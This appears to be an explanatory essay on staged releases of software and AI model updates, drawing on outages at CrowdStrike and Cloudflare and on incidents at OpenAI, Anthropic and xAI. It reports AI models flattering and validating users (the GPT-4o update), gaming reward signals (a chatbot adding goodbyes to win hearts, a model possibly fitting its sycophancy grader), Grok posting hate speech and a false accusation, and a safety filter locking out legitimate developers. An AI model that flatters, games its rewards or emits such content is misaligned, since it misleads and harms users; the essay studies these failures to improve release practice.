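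CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 fields defined for this type of file and the 20 values the sensor supplied. The mismatch did no harm at first, because CrowdStrike's tests and the first four files it released all accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific value there. The program that checked files before release approved this file because it was written as if the sensor would supply all 21 values.

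CrowdStrike had relied on those earlier releases as evidence that the new file was safe, although none of them had used the part that failed. A canary would have been much better evidence. Crashes are among the most visible faults, so d would have been close to 1. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Cloudflare's first outage, on 18 November 2025, began with a file for its bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file listed the traits the model considers. Cloudflare regenerated it every five minutes and sent it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past the software's limit of 200 traits. The software failed, and visitors to customers'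 websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the outage began, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Engineers had been making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The file came out good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. The gradual rollout protected nobody, because each file the database produced went to the whole network within minutes.

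The second outage came on 5 December. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually releasing a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a serious security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch, a feature flag for disabling things quickly. The switch sent the instruction to every server within seconds. No one had used it on that type of rule before, and it exposed an error that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected websites that accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

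Turning something off is therefore also an update, and it can contain its own fault. Automated alerts caught this one within three minutes, but the repair took more than 20 minutes after that. When an update reaches everyone in seconds, even very quick detection comes too late to limit how many people it affects.

### How the companies kept a fast path

Both companies had a reason to release updates fast. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer who gets new protection a week late is exposed for that week. CrowdStrike had designed its data files so that it could respond to threats at "operational speed", and Cloudflare had to keep its bot detector up to date with new bots. The same argument favours sending the pharmacy's correction to a wrong dose to everyone at once.

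But the argument did not cover everything that used the fast route. Turning off Cloudflare's testing tool protected no one, and the tool did not affect customers' traffic. The instruction to turn it off went everywhere at once because the kill switch worked that way. In *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the two outages, Cloudflare conceded that near-instant global changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

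CrowdStrike now sends each data file to a canary group first, then to a series of larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect results. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described this process to a congressional subcommittee, SecurityWeek reported. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), an automated system ran these releases. Customers could set separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a machine on a fixed version of the data. A hospital, for example, could update its office computers right away and the machines that run its wards later.

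Cloudflare completed its own remedy in spring 2026. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in steps, monitors the network's health at each one, and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for any risky type of configuration, including the bot file and the kind of switch that failed in December. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. The company expects a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

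These stages don't have to take long. Cloudflare has split one of its services into separate copies for different groups of customers, beginning with those on free plans, and it updates the least critical copies faster and more often. In one week it started more than 50 releases of that service. Crashes on the scale of July 2024 or November 2025 would show up in minutes, so even a very short canary release would catch most of them.

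Cloudflare also allows for emergencies. It says that its internal configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases", and it has improved its "break glass" procedures, which give staff extra powers in a crisis. During the 2025 outages, its own security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed, so the company built backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

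Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026) describes how the company also uses canaries and progressive rollouts for configuration changes. It argues that these safeguards matter more as AI helps programmers work faster.

### Bad answers return no error code

AI companies can use canary releases and feature flags to protect against faults that make a model unavailable. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change caused requests to several of Google's Gemini models to fail at a higher rate for just over two hours, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026). Engineers restored the service by rolling back the change. A canary with a control group is well suited to catching such a fault because each failed request returns an error that software can count.

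The pharmacy's 40-word rule would cause no failed requests, and answers would arrive sooner and cost less to produce. If the pharmacy compared 1% of its customers with the rest on failed requests and response time, the new version would pass and might look like an improvement. Neither metric would detect the missing question about other medicines, so d is zero for that fault and would stay at zero if the pharmacy enlarged the canary to 10% of customers or ran it for a month.

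The same metrics can also stop a good update. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that their system would flag a new version that took twice as long to respond but did a much better job. An AI company makes this kind of change whenever it raises a model's reasoning effort.

They found that good measures of health are "surprisingly rare" even for ordinary software, although a crashed program is at least plainly broken. Google likewise limits its 1% calculation to service availability and notes that it doesn't cover harms such as a data leak. To detect worse answers, an AI company has to find a way to judge the answers themselves.

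## Why did live testing pass the flattering GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by asking users to judge its answers. The users who tried it liked it. Three days after the full release, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, the company found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

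### How OpenAI built the update

The update merged several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the merged model's sycophancy.

The main suspected cause was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

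Changes that pass separately can fail when combined. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model drafts two replies to a poor business plan. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share of the reward that comes from approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
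| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply earns more reward than the candid one once approval makes up more than a third of the reward. If two changes each add 20 percentage points to approval's share, the candid reply still earns more when staff test either change alone, but the model that combines them learns to flatter.

### Four checks and one objection

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the merged model covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mainly on misuse by malicious users and on the model's answers about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used these tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

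None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The small A/B test came after the safety checks. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and then tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

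In the remaining check, experienced staff talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. The company informally calls this a "vibe check". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, but some reported that the model felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

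OpenAI had to choose between testers' unease and good test results. It launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision and Willison considered the biggest mistake of the episode. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, since a company that gave every uneasy tester a veto would also lose good updates. But this objection was specific enough to check. Staff could have taken a few hundred answers from each version in the A/B test, hidden which version wrote them, and counted how often each version praised the user without reason.

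### The release and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. OpenAI spent the weekend watching their feedback and its own data, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday, taking care not to cause new faults. On Tuesday, Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day.

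About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number who used the faulty version would have been lower, since some of them would have used other models or not used ChatGPT that weekend.

### What a larger or longer test would have shown

People may give a thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it flatters them, and the count is the same either way. With the same metrics, a larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

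An experiment at Meta shows how this can happen. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained the chatbot with this prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version trained hardest to win hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without that reward, but its score on Meta's offline measure of helpfulness fell by 16%.

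This version had also learned to add unnecessary goodbyes, because people often put a heart on the last message of a conversation. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by roughly half. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with repeated farewells.

Each version in the test answered about a million prompts, so at those rates the ordinary version would have received about 1,000 hearts and the other about 1,280. Chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a billion. With only 10,000 prompts each, the counts would have been about 10 and 13, too close to tell the versions apart. The larger test gave very strong evidence in favour of a version that scored lower on Meta's own measure of helpfulness.

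An offline test built from the same feedback would not have helped. Across ten earlier models, the predicted number of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the live results, so both tests would miss the same problems. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining the prediction with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI's April test had a similar weakness because user approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence for launch.

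A longer test might have revealed the problem if users had grown tired of the praise. OpenAI thought it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The experimental evidence on whether people like flattery is mixed.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

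Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their system prompts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In separate studies, nearly 400 people discussed policy or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the ordinary and most sycophantic versions significantly differently.

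By contrast, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The 1,500 participants faced a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, but it still gave people enough information to move them away from their initial leanings on average.

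These results are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to about the level of current models, then levels off or falls. If so, a longer test might have caught an extremely flattering version such as HH, but a less flattering one would still have passed.

Measuring how often people return can also count users who are doing badly as successes. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation, so heavy use may be a result of distress instead of its cause, but a company that counts daily returns as success would count these users among its best results either way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points to another harm that ratings of a chatbot would miss, because it appears in people's interactions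 with each other.

### Measures that could have caught the fault

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in the same small A/B test. It did so for its next major model, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), using a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In the expected-harm formula, measuring sycophancy raises the chance that a small test reveals the fault, and it exposes no additional users.

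OpenAI also tested GPT-5 offline on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both scores, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader rather than to flatter less. The sample of live answers is better evidence, particularly if people read some of them.

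Other tests need no opinion from the user. In one benchmark that Naveed and Fain used, a model reads two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. If it tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. Another benchmark presents the same piece of writing several times and changes only whether the user claims to have written it or to like it.

An A/B test also needs a sound version for comparison, and OpenAI didn't have one. GPT-4o's previous update, called GG internally and released in late March, was already sycophantic. Comparing HH with GG could show that flattery had increased, but an equally flattering new version would have passed. Google's advice to check a service against fixed targets as well as a control group applies here too.

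### How repeated releases can reward flattery

Even without the thumbs-up reward, users would still have some influence on training. People publish answers they like on the web, and companies train later models on web text. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this cycle can act as reinforcement learning even if nobody designs a reward.

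Researchers simulated the cycle of deployment and retraining with a small model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In each round, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a program discarded the failed attempts, and the researchers trained the next generation on the successes from that and earlier rounds. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. Most of the improvement came from discarding the failures. On one kind of puzzle, the fifth generation solved 154 on average when failures were discarded and 79 when they were kept, even though keeping them provided more than ten times as many training examples.

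The mathematical argument is short. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts a model's weights in this direction:

**(1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)**

Here N is the number of answers, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. The symbol ∇ marks the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. The reward Rᵢ is 1 if someone keeps the answer and 0 if they discard it. Discarded answers add nothing to the sum, so this is ordinary training on the answers people kept, apart from a constant that affects only the step size. Answers from earlier generations need an extra weighting, but the principle is the same.

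Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could work against safety training, and that biases in what people keep could accumulate over generations of models. If users tend to keep flattering answers, each release will make the next model more likely to flatter. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is, because its program could check every plan exactly, whereas people choose answers for many reasons. But it complicates OpenAI's argument that each deployment makes the next system safer, because a company may learn about a fault from its users while also training the next model to repeat it.

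### Does the episode support ship and fix?

A defender of releasing updates and fixing them afterwards can point out that the flattery got through four kinds of review, but ordinary use exposed it within two days of the full release. Staff reduced the flattery that same night and restored the old version soon afterwards. They might have learned less from another month of the same tests than they did from that weekend.

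But OpenAI learned of the fault from complaints, and it could have received those without releasing the update to everyone. The rollout took about a day, too little time to learn much from the first users before the rest received the update. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, at most 25 million people would have had it. Complaints from a group that large would probably have exposed the same flattery, though they might have taken longer to stand out.

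The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI rolled back to GG, although Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Because it had merged its changes into one model, it could not roll back the flattery alone. GG then stayed the default until August, more than four months after its release, when GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it.

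Altman and other executives had received earlier warnings in March, in emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. So the claim that faults show quickly in use was true of HH's absurd praise, but not of the milder sycophancy that came before it.

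The episode is therefore weak evidence for releasing an update to everyone at once, but much stronger evidence against using users' approval as the main test for release, however many users get the update first.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised a series of changes in its two statements on the episode. It had clearly carried out some of them by 2026.

| Promise | What followed |
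| --- | --- |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI published offline results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Improve the A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5's live answers |
| Let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good | Outsiders can't easily check this, since a blocked launch may leave no public trace |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise |
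| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | By March 2026, OpenAI's release notes covered changes as small as the removal of teaser phrases |
| Let users choose between personalities | Users could do this by October 2025 |

OpenAI also addressed problems other than sycophancy. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update that OpenAI made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot as well.

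OpenAI's promise of better release notes concerned ChatGPT, but outside researchers who audit a model through the API also need to know when it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that the same API endpoint (the address to which developers send requests) completely reversed its behaviour within two months.

The commercial pressure to please users also remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals".

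## Which model changes need a graduated rollout?

A company that changes its models several times a month can't spend weeks staging every change, so it needs a way to decide which ones to stage. Staging only big changes, such as a new model, is risky because several of the worst recent chatbot faults came from changes of a few lines. Engineers sometimes had test results suggesting that these small changes were safe.

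### Three small changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse by changing one setting, some code meant to save computing time, and one instruction in a prompt. None of these three changes altered the model's weights.

| Change | Live in 2026 | What Anthropic's checks had found | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
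| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No loss in several weeks of internal tests | Worse code, and a 3% drop on one broader test |

The checks failed for different reasons. Anthropic had measured the loss of quality from the lower default but misjudged how much users would mind. The clearing bug affected only idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. The tests of the word limit were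 too narrow, and the limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes.

The changes also made one another harder to identify. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower default and the clearing bug were both live. A user who complained of careless work on 1 April might have been affected by either or both, while another who had raised the effort setting and never left a session idle was affected by neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback. It then introduced the word limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing that week with the week before would have mixed the effects of the two.

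InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Another user pointed out that a person working with the agent sees a drop in quality and can correct course, but in an automated pipeline the damage may stay hidden until three tasks later.

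Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent. These would have helped most with the lower default, because a random comparison could have shown within days which setting people preferred. They would have helped less with the clearing bug unless someone had looked at idle sessions separately. Engineers had meant the change that caused that bug to save money and time without affecting quality, so Anthropic might not have released it gradually even under the new promise.

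### A month of misrouted requests

The serving faults of 2025 began with an even smaller exposure. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), on 5 August the company began misrouting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Nobody knew about the fault when engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how requests spread across machines. That change increased the misrouted share twentyfold, to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

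The routing was also "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%.

For 24 days, Anthropic had something much like a 1% canary that ran longer than many soak periods. Anthropic learned nothing from it because nobody knew that those requests formed a group, so nobody compared their answers with the rest. The company's benchmarks weren't sensitive enough to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with that day's change.

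Another fault came from deleting code. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. Without it, the compiler sometimes produced completely wrong results, even for a prompt that had worked on the previous request.

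In December 2025, Anthropic made another routing error, but this one dropped requests instead of misdirecting them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports a disruption of 78 minutes, from 13:25 to 14:43 Pacific time. The August error lasted about a month, until 4 September. Both were routing mistakes, so neither the size nor the type of the change explains the difference in duration. Unlike slightly worse answers, dropped requests produce error messages. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the August faults.

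### Changes to Grok's prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it, so a bad answer reaches people besides the user who asked.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). This time it promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without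 review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team (IT-Online).

Less than two months later, another change to the prompt caused worse damage. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, engineers updated code that runs before a request reaches the model, accidentally adding eleven outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the posts in the morning and turned Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

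xAI (2025) then tested the instructions to find which ones were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Under these instructions, Grok took its lead from hateful posts already in the thread. A reviewer might well have approved the line about tone, which looks like ordinary advice on good manners.

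xAI had tested Grok's model and its intended prompt before release, including against a range of simulated X users. Those tests could not cover instructions that other software added later. The promise made in May had the same gap, because it concerned employees who edit the prompt directly, whereas the outdated instructions came in through an update to other code.

The public also had to separate the effects of two changes. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In its own account, xAI blames the outdated instructions and doesn't discuss whether the earlier edit made them worse.

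The July posts were so flagrant that a canary release would probably have caught the fault after Grok had made far fewer of them. A canary might not have helped in May, because someone who can bypass a review can also bypass a staged release, unless the software that delivers the prompt blocks any change that skips the stages.

### Five properties that matter more than size

Five questions are a better guide than the number of lines changed:

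1. How badly could a likely fault hurt one person?
2. How soon would someone notice it?
3. Can the company undo the change, and would that also undo the harm?
4. How many users would share the fault at once?
5. Could the change interact with others that are already live?

In the expected-harm formula, h is severity and N is the number of users. The time a fault takes to appear affects both d, the chance that a canary reveals it, and T, how long it lasts after a full release. Interactions lower d because they make it harder to tell which change caused a problem. The formula leaves out reversibility because it covers only the harm that occurs before the company withdraws the update.

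Withdrawing an update may not undo all its effects. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok tagged an X account and accused a woman in a video of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the tagged account seemed unrelated to the woman. Many of Grok's posts later disappeared, but people had already read them. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the next model, Grok 4, had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme.

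If a fault in a model change could do severe or lasting harm, the company should choose the first users carefully. If the fault would take weeks to appear, the stages have to be longer. A change that would reach everyone at once needs a small first group, and one that could interact with another live change should wait or go to a separate group.

The table applies these questions to seven common changes. A short canary means releasing the update to one small group for a few hours to two days and comparing that group with a control group. Full staging means releasing it to several groups of increasing size, with a soak period and a gate between them. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises soak periods of hours and days, not minutes, that get longer with each successive group.

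| Change | Likely serious fault | When it would show | Undoing it | Who shares it at once | Interacts with | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt edit | Anything from a missing warning to hate speech | Hours if offensive, weeks if something is missing | Takes minutes, but earlier answers remain | Every user of the product | Other lines of the prompt, new models | Short canary; full staging if it restricts what the model can say |
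| Changed default | Weaker or slower answers | Days | Takes minutes | Everyone who hasn't chosen a setting | The prompt, the model | Short canary; immediate if it restores the old default |
| Serving optimisation | Corrupted or careless answers | Minutes for a crash, weeks for worse answers | Quick once someone finds the cause | Users of certain chips or kinds of session | Other serving changes, hidden faults | Short canary on every chip and kind of session |
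| Personality retrain | Flattery or emotional reliance | Days to months | May also lose the update's improvements | Everyone on the model | Other reward signals, later training | Full staging |
| New tool or memory feature | A harmful action or a leak of private data | Days, or longer for rare faults | Easy to turn off, but actions stand | People who have it on | Other tools | Full staging, starting with volunteers |
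| New flagship model | Help with a serious crime | Perhaps never, if the misuse stays hidden | Access can end, but the harm remains | Eventually everyone | Prompts and tools built for the old model | Vetted access first, then full staging |
| Tightened safety filter | Blocked legitimate work | Hours, if users get a notice | Takes minutes | Everyone who works on the subject | The model's own refusals | Immediate against a live threat; otherwise a short canary |

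These routes are defaults, and a change can need more care than the route in its row provides. For example, a new default for how a chatbot uses health data could expose private information, so it belongs with the memory features.

A serving optimisation gets a shorter rollout than a personality retrain, even though both can make answers worse without anyone noticing for weeks. The optimisation isn't supposed to change the quality of the answers, so engineers can compare old and new answers directly and investigate any drop. A personality retrain is meant to change the answers, so someone has to judge whether the new ones are better.

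OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that training a model for one personality can also change its other responses. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses. While training the model for it, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Nerdy personality produced two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, but the metaphors also spread to answers for people who had never chosen it.

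Restricting a change to users who opt in can limit the effects of a prompt but not those of training, because everyone on the model shares its weights. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but did not find it alarming. It withdrew the Nerdy personality and removed the reward in March 2026. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI found many goblins in its training examples. Goblins do little harm, but a habit of overconfidence about medicines could spread in the same way and be much harder to spot than an unusual word.

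The filter row is included because a new safety filter can also disrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it added classifiers to detect suspicious cybersecurity activity and warned that they might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that false alarms were locking people out of the model. OpenAI was rerouting flagged users but had not yet added notices to tell them.

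If a filter switches a programmer to a weaker model without notice, the programmer will probably report that the new model is bad, and the company may look for the fault in the model instead of the filter. The company therefore has to introduce the notice and the filter together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced extra checks on certain models in the API and Codex before adding them to ChatGPT, and showed users a message when a request needed them.

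A developer can also require vetting for only some uses of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming from the start, but OpenAI limited high-risk security work to vetted professionals and delayed full API access, which would have let people automate its use at scale. OpenAI's instructions for its later GPT-6 Cyber also require developers to list the network addresses they will use before they send any requests.

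### Urgent fixes

Staging can do harm when the update repairs a fault that is already hurting people, such as the pharmacy's wrong dose. Suppose the fault appears in one answer in a thousand, or 400 times a day. An engineer has written a correction, but it has a 1% chance of containing a new fault that would spoil a tenth of all answers. After a full release, staff would need half a day to notice the new fault and reverse the correction.

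| Plan | Wrong doses while customers wait | Expected bad answers from the correction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1% for an hour, then everyone | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| 1% for a week, then everyone | 2,772 | 28 | 2,800 |

The week-long canary is clearly a mistake, even if it always catches a bad correction. The hour-long canary is better than releasing to everyone at once, as long as someone reads the answers. Its 4,000 customers would ask roughly 167 questions in that hour, and a bad correction would spoil about 17 of the answers, so the table uses a 90% chance that staff would catch it.

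For a small canary, skipping it is worthwhile when

**h · t > p · d · h′ · T**

Here h is the harm the known fault does per user-day, t is the length of the canary in days, and p is the chance that the correction is faulty. The canary reveals a faulty correction with probability d. If it doesn't, the correction does harm h′ per user-day for the T days it takes to reverse a full release. With the pharmacy's numbers, the company should skip even the one-hour canary only if p is below about one in a thousand.

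Restoring the previous version may meet that standard because the company has just seen it work, but a fix that has never been run rarely will. Even removing something can be risky, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround and Cloudflare found when it used a kill switch.

Microsoft's guidance allows teams to speed up approvals and tests and shorten soak periods in an emergency. Any tests they have to skip should still run as soon as possible alongside the release. Microsoft also wants each team to decide beforehand who can approve the faster route and on what criteria. Otherwise an engineer under pressure, possibly the one who wrote the fix, has to judge whether the problem is urgent enough to justify it.

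An AI company should also limit the fast route to the correction itself. Someone has to watch the results for the first hours, with the previous version ready to restore. The company has to check that the fix reached users. After Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn the word limit, a Reddit user reported that the instructions were still in the system prompt, according to InfoQ.

A company can often stop the harm before it has a fix. When xAI turned Grok off on X, it gained time to find the responsible lines, delete them, and rerun simulations of the posts that had triggered the abuse. The pharmacy could likewise have its chatbot send all dosing questions to a pharmacist for a day. That would be inconvenient, but it would remove the reason to rush the correction.

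A prompt edit can also serve as a temporary fix while a slower one goes through its rollout stages. OpenAI used one against GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and another a year later to tell GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins. Prompt edits are quick to make and reverse, which makes them useful in an emergency. They should still be tested, because Anthropic's word limit was also meant to correct a model's bad habit. Opus 4.7's wordiness wasn't hurting anyone, so the company had time to try the limit on a small group first.

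### The objection that staging slows everything

Microsoft is stricter than the table, warning that "there are no low-risk deployments to production". It wants the same level of risk management for every change, including a feature flag or a line of configuration. An engineer at an AI company could object that this would slow down fixes and leave users on a confusing mix of versions.

Overlapping rollouts can cause serious confusion. A company that starts one update a day and runs each for a week has seven in progress at any time. If a separate flag controls each one, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations, and nobody will have tested most of them. Anthropic's clearing bug was hard to reproduce partly because other experiments were running at the time. Combining the seven updates into one weekly release would leave only two versions, but if that release went wrong, engineers would have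 to work out which update was responsible. OpenAI had this problem with the merged GPT-4o update. Microsoft prefers frequent small releases because problems in them are easier to resolve.

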